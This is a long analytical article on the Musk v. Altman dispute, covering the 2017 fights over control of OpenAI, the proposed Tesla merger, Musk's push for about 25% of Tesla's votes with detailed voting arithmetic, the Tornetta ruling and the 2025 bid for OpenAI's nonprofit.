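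Early in October, Zilis relayed Musk's conditions for treating the co-founders as committed. OpenAI lists them as two more board seats for Musk, a non-solicit agreement and a promise not to quit for some period, which Brockman testified was two years. The co-founders never accepted, and the quarterly donations did not resume.

Musk's demand for two extra seats on the charity's board weakens his case that his control would have been temporary. In the for-profit company, he could argue that new investors would dilute his stake. A charity issues no shares, so his board seats would not have been diluted in a comparable way. He may have wanted them mainly to protect himself as a donor, because he no longer trusted the people spending his money, but he would have kept them until he or the board decided otherwise.

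### A written limit, and what would happen if he died

Altman told the jury that Musk had said he wanted control only in the company's early days but would not put that in a contract, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman did not expect him to step back voluntarily. He based this partly on his experience that start-up leaders rarely give up power over a successful company, KEYT reported. According to Quartz, he also thought that Musk generally did not trust others with important decisions and had a personal rule of joining only ventures he controlled.

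Altman had an obvious interest in the case, and his honesty was an issue at the trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman, "Are you completely trustworthy?" The day before, Sutskever had confirmed writing a 2023 memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

The documents from 2017 support part of what Altman said. Zilis recorded the demand for a binding limit, Musk's later email contained none, and the co-founders were still worrying about his "current intent" on September 20. They would have had little reason to write that if he had agreed to a deadline. The documents do not show that anyone presented Musk with a contract and that he refused to sign it. The main evidence for that is Altman's word.

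The co-founders also asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. Altman, who called the answer "particularly hair-raising", recalled under oath that Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children". OpenAI had written in January 2026 that Musk surprised the others "by talking about his children controlling AGI". Musk sounds more tentative in Altman's account, as if he had not expected the question.

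The answer still mattered, because it was close to what would have happened by default. People can normally leave their shares to their heirs. Musk's four board seats came with a class of stock, so whoever inherited his shares would probably have gained the power to fill those seats, unless the company's documents said otherwise. His assurance that he didn't want to control the final AGI would not have bound his heirs.

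Musk had finished testifying about the 2017 talks almost two weeks before Altman took the stand, and his reported testimony offers only a general answer. According to Bloomberg, he denied that he had wanted total control indefinitely and described the talks about a for-profit as mere "brainstorming". The talks had gone further than that, producing a cap table accurate to a hundredth of a percent and a registered Delaware company. OpenAI argued at the trial that he had given no assurance he would ever relinquish his board majority.

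### What the co-founders wanted for themselves

Musk had a different explanation for the refusal. He testified that Brockman and Sutskever "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously", and that they really wanted as large a share of a for-profit company as they could get. He was largely right on the first point. The parties had signed nothing, but a week before the "Honest Thoughts" email he had good reason to think they were close to a deal.

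The charge about money also has some support. Brockman wrote in his 2017 journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He now has a stake in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion, and Molo asked him why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Musk told jurors that if the others wanted to get rich, they should have started a for-profit instead of getting rich off a nonprofit they had him fund (Michigan Public, 2026).

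In the September 20 email, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. By their account, this had pushed them toward Musk's terms, because they had not pressed him on control while their own equity seemed "good enough". That is plausible, because the cap table gave Brockman 11.01%, and he would have had his $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion, even with Musk in full control. Greed alone would have been a reason for him to sign, unless he thought he could get a bigger share without Musk.

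Altman's interest was more direct, because he wanted to be CEO. Brockman testified that Altman was the only candidate besides Musk. At one meeting Musk had seemed open to Altman taking the job, before he "said people needed to know he was in charge", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Any objection to Musk's control therefore also helped Altman's chances.

Brockman and Sutskever noticed this at the time. In the part of the email addressed to Altman, they wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment during the talks, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. In the same email, they credited him with having "stood his ground" on long-term control of AGI while they were ready to ignore the subject, and called him a counterbalance to Musk. Altman could have wanted the job and also believed, as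 he told the jury, that AGI should not be "under the control of any one person, no matter how good their intents".

Altman testified that the division of equity had bothered him too, because it undervalued the other founders' work, and that he had wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever. But Zilis had reported to Musk on September 22 that Altman had lost a lot of trust in the two men and found their messages inconsistent and at times childish. Altman had told them he needed ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

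Brockman's private notes from that November are the most damaging evidence about the co-founders' motives. After a breakfast with Sutskever on November 6, he wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", the kind of for-profit company they had been negotiating over with Musk. He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him. He thought converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

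OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining to himself why Musk's co-founders could not accept his October conditions. It says that promising to stay with the nonprofit and then converting it would have been deceptive, so they made no such promise, and that they had told Musk and his staff they preferred a for-profit. The fuller notes give this reading some support, since Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". They also show that Musk's suspicion in September was partly correct, because within seven weeks of the talks collapsing two of his co-founders wanted the company without him. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge eventually dismissed Musk's claims against OpenAI.

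They still cared about control, however. In the same notes, Brockman ranked a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure" first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something of their own third. Altman said that day that he would like Musk to stay on the board and "not go to war". Sutskever felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to make the nonprofit work. They left him on the board and looked for donors.

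## Why did Musk want OpenAI inside Tesla?

Musk's stated reason was that only Tesla could ever pay for research on Google's scale. He was right that donations would not be enough, but that does not explain why OpenAI had to become part of a company he already ran. He raised the idea only weeks after his co-founders had refused to give him control of a new company.

### His terms for staying a charity

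Musk's October 2017 conditions for keeping OpenAI a nonprofit were two more board seats, a promise not to quit and a ban on poaching staff. According to OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever did not accept them because they doubted that a charity could raise enough money and worried that Musk could still start a competitor.

The poaching ban would have restricted them more than Musk. That same month, he emailed Ben Rapoport, a co-founder of Neuralink, telling him to hire "independently or directly from OpenAI". Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the email among the trial exhibits.

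Two more seats would probably have given Musk three votes out of seven, one short of a majority. OpenAI's board seems to have had five members, because Zilis wrote in March 2018 of a "potential fifth" to take Musk's place. *Musk’s biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026) reports that he also seems to have suggested seats for three aides, Zilis, Teller and Birchall, so that he would control the nonprofit. Adding them to a five-member board would have given him four votes out of eight, enough to block any decision but one too few to pass it.

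Brockman and Sutskever asked Zilis whether a for-profit with Musk was still possible. She told them it might be, but not for six to nine months, while he concentrated on producing Tesla's Model 3. A few weeks later Musk told them it was lucky that the for-profit had fallen through, since it could never have raised enough money. He now wanted OpenAI to join Tesla.

### The offer

According to OpenAI, the lab would have had a billion-dollar budget immediately inside Tesla, growing exponentially after that. This was about 30 times its 2017 income. But Brockman wrote in November 2017 that the lab needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", so the appeal of Tesla's money was in funding later years.

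Zilis testified that Musk proposed making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary and that the other three founders refused, Techzine reported. She had also emailed him a list of ideas, Lopatto writes, which included making OpenAI a public benefit corporation owned by Tesla, recruiting Altman as the "anchor" of a Tesla AI lab, and hiring Hassabis. The founders had worried about a possible "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. Zilis thought Hassabis was "just amoral" and that time with Musk might make him think about humanity more.

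Altman might also have joined Tesla's board. Zilis told the jury that this "was on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). Lopatto writes that Musk did offer him the seat, as part of a plan for a "world-class AI lab" inside Tesla. As a Tesla director, Altman would have had only one vote on whether Musk stayed CEO. Under the September plan, he, Brockman and Sutskever would have had three of the first seven votes.

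### Whom the lab would have answered to

At Tesla, Musk would have been the researchers' CEO from the first day, with power over their budget and projects. The directors above him had duties to Tesla and its shareholders, whereas OpenAI's directors had to serve a charitable purpose.

Brockman and Sutskever had already raised this objection in their "Honest Thoughts" email. They expected any purchase of the chip start-up Cerebras to go through Tesla, and wrote that Tesla's duty to maximize shareholder return was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". The objection is stronger when Tesla would own the whole lab. Tesla's board would have needed a reason connected to Tesla's interests to hold back a system that looked unsafe but would have sold a lot of cars, while OpenAI's board could have done so for the public's sake alone. A public benefit subsidiary would have eased this problem, but Tesla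 would have chosen the subsidiary's directors.

Musk would have had less formal power at Tesla than on a seven-member board with four of his own appointees. He did not own a majority of Tesla, its directors could dismiss him, and he later asked for more votes there. But his co-founders would have lost more, with no guaranteed board seats, no veto over new directors and no date on which his authority ended. On the issue that had broken up the September talks, Tesla was a worse deal for them than the one they had just turned down.

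Moving OpenAI into Tesla would also have made it more secretive. When Zilis passed Musk's idea on to Sutskever, she suggested that the AGI work might be "buried" in the car company. She defended this in court, saying all four founders believed that in the early phase a lab should avoid setting off an arms race, according to *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). That is a serious argument, and Musk had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science. Still, a hidden AGI project under one chief executive looks a lot like the secluded project Musk had feared Hassabis would run.

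OpenAI staff had already worked for Tesla. In early 2017 Musk asked for help with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and Brockman, Sutskever, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy spent months on it. "It was pretty clear this was not something we could say no to," Brockman testified, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Musk then hired Karpathy to lead Tesla's computer-vision work. He wrote in June 2017 that OpenAI's people would "want to kill me" for the hire, but that it was necessary. A year earlier, when he asked Nvidia's CEO for an early supercomputer, he stressed that OpenAI was "unaffiliated with Tesla". As the charity's main donor, he could evidently get its researchers to work for his car company without any formal authority over them.

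### Why the co-founders declined

OpenAI's explanation is that its team did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman's notes of November 6, 2017 give more detail. Altman suggested telling Musk that they wanted to do OpenAI, and that he was welcome to run his own effort inside Tesla. Altman could imagine some cooperation, depending on how much OpenAI would rely on Tesla, and thought Musk might get hardware built there. Sutskever did not want Tesla to be their only strategy. Brockman wrote that a B-corp would have been their first choice, but that they preferred "the non-profit to tesla".

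They were open to a connection with Tesla but not to being locked into it. Refusing carried a risk, because they expected Musk to build a competitor at Tesla whatever they did, and Brockman doubted that this would "end in a good place". According to CBS News, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had repeatedly tried to have Tesla absorb OpenAI and that this would not have fitted OpenAI's mission.

### Karpathy's argument

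Musk briefly backed a different plan. According to OpenAI, he agreed in mid-January 2018 that it should raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, and said this solved the long-term funding problem. Members of OpenAI's safety team had concerns, the other founders lost enthusiasm for the idea, and by the end of the month Musk had rejected it too.

On January 31 Karpathy sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, while the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could think of two remedies, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and "perhaps both simultaneously". OpenAI's timeline summarizes this as certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", but Musk did not state that condition that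 day.

Musk asked Karpathy what made sense. Karpathy replied just before midnight, in an email that *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gives in full. His argument went as follows:

1. Leading AI research is expensive. DeepMind's operating costs were about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and might since have reached $500 million a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $20 billion, so it could cover even the higher figure with 2.5% of that.
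2. Computing power was probably necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. The core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and anyone could quickly copy a published improvement.
3. OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not compete at this scale. If it kept publishing its research anyway, it might be helping Google "for free".
4. Becoming a for-profit would probably attract a lot of investment. But building a product from scratch would take attention away from research, and investors might push the lab in the wrong directions.
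5. The most promising option was to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Apple and Amazon would not work because their cultures were incompatible.
6. Tesla had already built the "first stage" of a rocket: the Model 3's supply chain, onboard computer and internet connection. The second stage was full self-driving, which OpenAI could speed up and which might work in two to three years. Tesla would then sell far more vehicles, its market value could rise to what was apparently meant as hundreds of billions of dollars, and the revenue would pay for AI research.

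Karpathy wrote in an email that he could see nothing besides Tesla that might reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, writing that "Andrej is exactly right" and calling Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". He thought even Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, though not zero.

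Karpathy worked for Musk, so he was not neutral, but his account of the costs was sound. The comparison between steps 4 and 6 is weak. A self-driving car is also a product, and a very hard one to build, so it would have taken researchers' attention too. Tesla's investors could also have pushed the lab in the wrong directions.

Tesla also had no profits to spend on OpenAI in 2018, since it lost money that year and the next. Musk had told Brockman in November that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week, adding, "have you seen that company's financials?" The lab's first billion would therefore have come from investors Musk persuaded, and he could have tried to persuade them to fund an independent OpenAI instead.

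### Musk leaves

Brockman answered Musk on the evening of January 31, about an hour before Karpathy did. He thought the best future would come from "a major expansion of OpenAI" and that OpenAI should try its best to stay a nonprofit, though he reported a "very large appetite" for investment. Musk had warned that he would cut his involvement to near zero if things were not fixed, because he would not accept that people's perception of his influence "doesn't match the reality".

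Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff on February 20, 2018. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla as his reason for leaving. OpenAI says he encouraged the team to pursue its own path to raising billions a year and told them he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, which he believed was the only way to get that much money.

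According to TechCentral.ie, Brockman testified that Musk also said he would do this without regard for safety, and quoted a remark about "sheep" dictating safety while the "wolves" did not. This is an opponent's recollection eight years later. The remark may have meant only that caution was pointless if Google ignored it, but that would still be an odd conclusion for someone who had founded OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google.

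When Musk resigned, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He said yes, but added that they would actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. He also thought OpenAI would have "little chance" of being a serious force if he concentrated on an AGI lab at Tesla. According to The Verge, he also wrote to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with Google and would try to do so through Tesla.

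A month later Karpathy had three candidates lined up and was drafting an announcement for a "full-stack AI lab". Musk was still technically on OpenAI's board, because he had not yet sent his one-line resignation email. But Musk never built the AGI lab at Tesla, and Zilis described the lab in court as "an idea on paper".

### Money or control?

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that the merger was part of an attempt to take control, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Altman testified that Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI and "didn't want to be associated with something he couldn't control" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). Lopatto, who read Zilis's messages as they came out in court, also concluded that Musk minded only not being in control.

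There is good evidence that Musk also cared about funding OpenAI. He briefly supported the ICO, which would have funded it outside Tesla, and on January 31 he still listed a bigger OpenAI as one of two remedies. When he left, he encouraged the others to keep raising money without him. He would have had little reason to do any of this if he had wanted only control.

A company can fund a lab without absorbing it, as Microsoft later did when it invested $13 billion in OpenAI while the nonprofit kept formal control. Musk could have proposed that Tesla buy a minority stake or pay for research on self-driving. Instead, soon after asking for extra seats on the nonprofit's board, he wanted a merger that would put the lab under him. His fear of Google probably convinced him that OpenAI needed a rich partner, and his distrust of his co-founders probably explains why he wanted his own company to be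 that partner and to own the lab outright.

Musk was right that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year, and in March 2019 it acknowledged that it had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. But Tesla was not the only path. In December 2018 Musk had said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google was "0%. Not 1%." Less than three months later, OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and raised its first round from investors led by Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla. It has since raised more than $100 billion, and investors recently valued it at $852 billion, slightly more than the $800 billion valuation Karpathy gave for Google in his email. Musk had called that email "exactly right," but Karpathy's forecast was better than Musk's because he expected a for-profit to attract a lot of investment.

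It is harder to judge how well Tesla would have done. A billion-dollar budget that doubled every year would have totaled $15 billion over four years, more than Microsoft's whole investment. But Karpathy had hoped Tesla would have full self-driving by 2021, and it did not, so the revenue meant to pay for the research would not have arrived on time. Tesla's market value climbed to hundreds of billions of dollars in 2020, and from then on the company could have funded a large lab by selling shares, if its directors had agreed.

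## Why does Musk want about 25% of the votes at Tesla before it builds robots?

Musk says he wants enough votes that activist shareholders cannot easily remove him from Tesla, but not so many that nobody can overrule him. He worries that someone else could take over the company and its robots. Many Tesla shareholders do not vote, so the stake of almost 20% he has had since June 2026 probably already gives him the protection he described, and 25% would give him more than he said he needed.

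### The demand

By 2024 Tesla was developing its own self-driving software and a humanoid robot called Optimus. On January 15 of that year, Musk wrote on X, his social network, that he was "uncomfortable growing Tesla to be a leader in AI & robotics" without about 25% of the votes. He wanted "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". Otherwise, he wrote, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla (The Washington Times, 2024). He then owned about 13% of the company, down from about 22% in 2018, partly because he had sold Tesla stock to buy Twitter, now X.

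According to Jobs & Hire's *Elon Musk Pushing AI Advancements, Seeks 25% Voting Power* (2024), Musk said that with 25%, other shareholders could still override him if twice as many voted against him as for him, but that with 15% or less, a takeover would be too easy. His arithmetic works if every share votes. At 25%, the other shareholders would have to split 50 to 25 against him, while at 15% they would have to split only 50 to 35. He also said he would have accepted dual-class shares, but understood that Delaware law ruled them out for a company already on the stock market. His willingness to accept them supports his claim that he wanted votes more than money.

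In 2017, Musk also named a quarter as the minimum for his share of OpenAI's board. A quarter of the shareholder votes gives more power than a quarter of the board seats, because directors usually vote and many shareholders don't.

In July 2025 Musk told investors that he wanted enough control that activist shareholders could not easily oust him, but he accepted that the board should be able to fire him if he went "crazy", according to Fortune (2025). In October he made the same point about robots. If Tesla built a "robot army", he asked, "do I have at least a strong influence over that robot army?" He specified "not control, but strong influence". Michigan Public's *Tesla shareholders approve Elon Musk's trillion-dollar pay package* (2025) quotes the remark and reports that he imagines a robot for every person on Earth, all running Tesla's software.

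If that happened, whoever ran Tesla could change the behavior of billions of machines with a software update, and a hostile takeover would matter to far more people than Tesla's shareholders. Musk wrote on X that control of Tesla "could affect the future of civilization". *Control of Tesla Is at Stake in Vote* (Ewing, 2025) reports that his supporters took this to mean he wanted to keep it out of the wrong hands.

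This is a good argument for making Tesla hard to take over, but a weaker one for giving Musk the extra votes, because it also becomes more important that somebody can overrule him as the robots become more powerful. "Strong influence" also understates his position. As CEO he directs the work on the robots with either 13% or 25% of the votes, and the extra votes would make him harder to replace.

### How the 2025 award turns into votes

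Tesla's board granted Musk a new pay award in September 2025. The board's chair, Robyn Denholm, said the award was "less about compensation and more about the voting influence". It consists of 423,743,904 shares in twelve equal tranches, each equal to about 1% of the company.

Musk earns a tranche only if Tesla reaches a target market value and meets an operational target. The highest market value target is $8.5 trillion, compared with about $1.5 trillion at the time of the vote. The operational targets include a million robots, 10 million subscriptions to self-driving software, and yearly adjusted earnings of $400 billion, up from $17 billion in 2024.

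To earn the last two tranches, he also has to develop a succession plan, according to Meridian Compensation Partners (2025). If he still works at Tesla, shares he earns in the first five years become fully his seven and a half years after the grant, and later ones after ten years. Until he earns the shares, Tesla's corporate secretary votes them in the same proportions as other shareholders vote theirs, so they cannot change the outcome in his favor.

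Tesla's *Form 10-K/A* (2026) gives the holdings needed to calculate what share of the votes Musk could have with the award. The table starts from the end of 2025 and assumes Tesla issues no other shares.

| What Musk could vote | Shares (millions) | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| The shares he owned outright | 413 | 12.8% |
| Those plus his options from a 2018 pay award | 717 | 20.3% |
| Those plus all twelve new tranches | 1,141 | 28.8% |
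| The same, after selling 37% of the new shares to pay tax | 984 | 24.8% |

The last row uses the top federal income tax rate and ignores other taxes. The result is almost exactly the 25% Musk had asked for.

The targets are less strict than they look. The board can excuse a missed product target because of war, natural disaster, regulators or other circumstances. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, found that Musk could earn at least three tranches without meeting any operational target, which would add a little over two percentage points to his votes. Denholm replied that nothing excuses him from the market-value targets. Those targets protect shareholders from paying for failure, but meeting them does not show that the robots are safe or that his power over them is limited.

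### The shareholder vote

Glass Lewis and its main competitor, ISS, advised shareholders to reject the award, and Musk accused them of "corporate terrorism". Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of Tesla's larger investors, voted against it because of the award's size, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on one man. Thomas DiNapoli, who oversees New York State's pension fund, called the award "pay for unchecked power". SHARE (2025), a Canadian shareholder group, objected in a letter to investors that most of the directors who would apply the terms had close ties to Musk.

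Denholm, the chair of Tesla's board, warned shareholders that if they voted no, Musk might give up his executive position and Tesla could lose his "time, talent and vision". Musk's supporters told Ewing that threatening to walk out was a normal way to negotiate. Randall Peterson, who studies corporate boards at London Business School, considered Tesla's dependence on a single executive a red flag. Musk had used similar pressure at OpenAI in 2017, when he said he would stop funding the nonprofit. At Tesla the chair passed on the warning for him, which suggests that he already had considerable influence before he received any new votes.

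Shareholders approved the award on November 6, 2025. Preliminary results put support at 75%, and PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award* lists it as 77%. Musk could vote his own shares, about 15% of the total by Ewing's count. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, had said beforehand that Tesla's reputation would suffer if fewer than half of the outside shares backed the award. If 70% of the outside shares voted, around seven in ten of those were in favor. So Musk did not force the award through with his own votes, since most of the other owners who voted were willing to give him more power. They did so after hearing that he might leave.

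The award has not yet given Musk any votes. Tesla said in May 2026 that he had earned none of its twelve tranches (IANS, *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat*, 2026).

### *Tornetta v. Musk*

Musk's votes have risen since then because of the 2018 award, which he nearly lost in court. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, had sued to cancel it. On January 30, 2024, two weeks after Musk asked for 25%, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for Tornetta.

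Musk owned about 22% of Tesla when the board granted him the 2018 award. Under Delaware law, a shareholder with less than half of the votes can still count as controlling if he controls the company in practice or just the particular deal. McCormick found that Musk had "transaction-specific control" over the award, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. He and the directors therefore had to prove that the award was entirely fair to Tesla, and they failed. She concluded that many directors were too close to Musk, personally or financially, and that shareholders had approved the award based on misleading information.

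Tesla's shareholders approved the award again later in 2024, but McCormick refused to change her ruling. On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the award because canceling all of it was the wrong remedy, and gave Tornetta $1 in damages. The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors were liable at all (quoted in O'Connell, 2025). Bell, Kristy and Grasso note in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* that the court did not settle the questions about Musk's status as a controlling shareholder.

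The higher court therefore neither endorsed nor rejected McCormick's finding of control. The finding is good evidence that 22% of the votes, combined with Musk's position as CEO and his ties to the directors, was enough to control one important decision. But it covers only his pay, where he had more reason to press the board than on most matters, so it does not establish that he could have had his way on everything.

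The reinstated award gave Musk most of the votes he lacked. Electrek's *Elon Musk gets a $116 billion Tesla payday* (2026) reports that he exercised all 303,960,630 of his options on June 16, 2026. Tesla kept about 17.5 million of the shares to cover the exercise price, which left him with 286 million new ones. He cannot sell them before January 2028, but he can vote them now. Musk's *Schedule 13G* (2026), filed the next day, puts his holding at 699,580,882 shares, or 19.9%. In April, once the 2018 award was safe, he had forfeited an interim award of 96 million shares.

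From this higher base, Musk would pass 25% of the votes with the seventh of the twelve new tranches, if he sold no shares and Tesla issued no other shares.

### How far 20% or 25% would go

Suppose an activist investor wants a new CEO and puts up three candidates for Tesla's board in 2027. Musk backs the three sitting directors. Holders of 70% of the other shares vote, which is a reasonable assumption for a company with so many small investors.

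1. Musk votes his 700 million shares. The other shareholders have 2,823 million and vote 1,976 million of them.
2. That makes 2,676 million votes, so a side needs more than 1,338 million to win. The unearned shares from the 2025 award follow everyone else's and cannot change the result.
3. If the other shareholders favor the activist by 60% to 40%, the activist gets 1,186 million votes. The sitting directors get 790 million from outsiders and 700 million from Musk, and win with 56%.
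4. To beat him, the activist needs 1,338 million of the 1,976 million outside votes, or 68%.

That is slightly more than two outside votes against Musk for every one on his side, the ratio he said he wanted from a 25% stake. The next table shows the share of outside votes his opponents would need if his stake were larger or smaller.

| Musk's votes | Opposition needed if every share votes | Opposition needed if 70% of outside shares vote |
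|---|---|---|
| 13% | 57% | 61% |
| 19.9% | 62% | 68% |
| 25% | 67% | 74% |
| 28.8% | 70% | 79% |

If Musk held 25% of the votes, his opponents could still outvote him in theory, but they would need almost three outside votes for every one he won.

An activist would also have to win two annual elections in a row to replace a majority of Tesla's board, because its nine directors serve three-year terms and shareholders elect three of them each year. 胡 (2026) reported in *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that shareholders gave Musk, Denholm and JB Straubel new terms on December 3, 2026. At the regular elections, Musk's opponents could not win a majority of the board before 2028.

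Some decisions need more than a majority of the votes cast. A merger with SpaceX, which the two companies are discussing, would need the votes of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Under that rule, an unvoted share counts as a no. With the same turnout as before, a merger would need about 86% of the outside votes if Musk opposed it and about 51% if he supported it. These figures include the unearned award shares, which count as outstanding and are voted in line with the other votes.

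Tesla has also required the approval of two-thirds of all outstanding shares for certain changes to its governing documents. In 2025 it asked shareholders to abolish such requirements, according to the voting record of the wealth manager Brewin Dolphin. Where a two-thirds rule applies and only 70% of outside shares vote, Musk can block a change alone, and he could have done so with 13% of the shares.

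Tesla has since found a way to bring in more votes for the board. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, let it offer small investors a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. Investors can exclude mergers and contested elections, override any single vote or cancel (Lambert 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*). There is no matching option to vote against the board. If holders of another 5% of the outside shares, who would otherwise not vote, signed up without excluding anything, the activist in the example would need 71% of the remaining outside votes instead of 68%. This helps Musk only while the board supports him, as it did in 2026 when it asked shareholders to re-elect him.

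With 25% of the votes, Musk could therefore block most major changes, and removing him would take years and a very large majority. But he could not pass anything alone and could still be outvoted, so he would not control Tesla in the ordinary sense. Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller, went too far when he compared the plan to the "near-absolute control" of the robber barons. Musk's phrase, "not control, but strong influence", is also misleading, because it leaves out that he already runs the company and that his brother and several old associates sit on its board.

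### The threat to build elsewhere

When Musk posted his threat to build AI outside Tesla, he had already started his own AI company, xAI, ten months earlier, in March 2023. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that, according to governance experts, the threat could conflict with his duties as Tesla's CEO. A chief executive is supposed to pursue good opportunities for the company's benefit, not withhold them until its owners give him more power.

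In June 2024, CNBC reported on internal emails from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. According to the emails, Musk had 12,000 Nvidia H100 processors originally meant for Tesla sent to X, which shared computing resources with xAI. In exchange, Tesla was to get 12,000 chips from X's later orders. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on and that they would have sat in a warehouse until an extension of its Texas factory was ready.

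If he was right, the swap did Tesla little harm, and it was sensible to let someone use the chips. Tesla had to wait for its chips but did not lose them outright. But Musk was on both sides of the exchange, and he had a larger personal stake in the companies that went first. Tesla's other shareholders could not know whether he would have made the same choice for a company he didn't own.

The same month, shareholders including the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware on the company's behalf. They argued that Musk had breached his duties by founding a competing AI company and moving staff and resources to it, and that the directors had let him. Musk had already responded publicly to part of this complaint, saying that an engineer who left Tesla for xAI would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. That may well be true of some researchers, but it does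 not explain why Tesla couldn't have offered them the work they wanted.

Shareholders would find it harder to bring a suit like this today. After the *Tornetta* ruling, Tesla moved its legal home to Texas and used a state law to bar anyone with less than 3% of its shares from suing on its behalf. When Tesla was worth $1.4 trillion, that was a stake of $42 billion. Tornetta had only nine shares, and even DiNapoli's pension fund, with about $1.5 billion in Tesla stock, would have needed 27 partners of the same size to sue.

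Tesla's board replies that the rule protects the company from people who do not represent a significant number of shareholders, and that smaller investors can join together to reach 3%. DiNapoli calls that impractical. The rule matters for control because the courts were the only place where a small shareholder had successfully challenged Musk's influence, at least until the appeal.

Tesla has meanwhile become a customer, supplier and part-owner of xAI, which Musk built outside Tesla. Tesla says it took in about $430 million from xAI in 2025, mostly for large batteries. In January 2026 it agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, and after SpaceX bought xAI, Tesla received SpaceX shares instead. The investment gives Tesla's shareholders some of the gains from xAI, but they would have received all of them if Musk had built the same business inside Tesla.

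He has not withheld the robots, however. Tesla's *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026), published for its December meeting, lists a high-volume Optimus production line in Fremont, California, among the year's projects. Tesla was building the line while Musk had less than 20% of the votes. He may have been satisfied with a path to 25%, or he may have made the threat mainly to get one.

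## What would the 2025 bid for OpenAI's nonprofit have given Musk?

The bid would have given a group of buyers led by Musk control of OpenAI. The nonprofit would have received $97.4 billion in cash and lost its authority over the technology. It is unclear how much of that control Musk himself would have held, because the published terms did not divide the votes among the buyers. OpenAI's board rejected the bid within four days. Musk seems mainly to have wanted to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring or make it more expensive, though he may also have been willing to buy.

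### The offer

On February 10, 2025, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff sent OpenAI's ten directors a letter of intent, which sets out proposed terms before a binding contract. Toberoff (2025) offered $97.375 billion for all the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, and expected to pay entirely in cash. He named seven buyers, "and others": xAI and the investment firms Baron Capital, Valor, Atreides, Vy Fund III, Emanuel Capital and Eight Partners VC. SiliconANGLE's *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI* (2025) reports that one of the firms had links to Ari Emanuel, the head of a talent agency.

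OpenAI's lawyers made the letter public two days later by filing it in Musk's lawsuit against the company (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline*). The letter committed the buyers to very little. Under its terms, they could inspect OpenAI's accounts and records, interview its staff, and withdraw if, in their "sole discretion", the results did not satisfy them. Each side would pay its own costs. The offer would expire on May 10, or sooner if OpenAI declined in writing.

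One of the buyers, xAI, was a direct competitor of OpenAI. Buyers normally inspect a company before paying for it, so xAI could have learned a lot about OpenAI's finances and technology without completing the purchase. Kowatek's *Elon Musk’s full offer letter to buy OpenAI reveals five key details* points out this risk.

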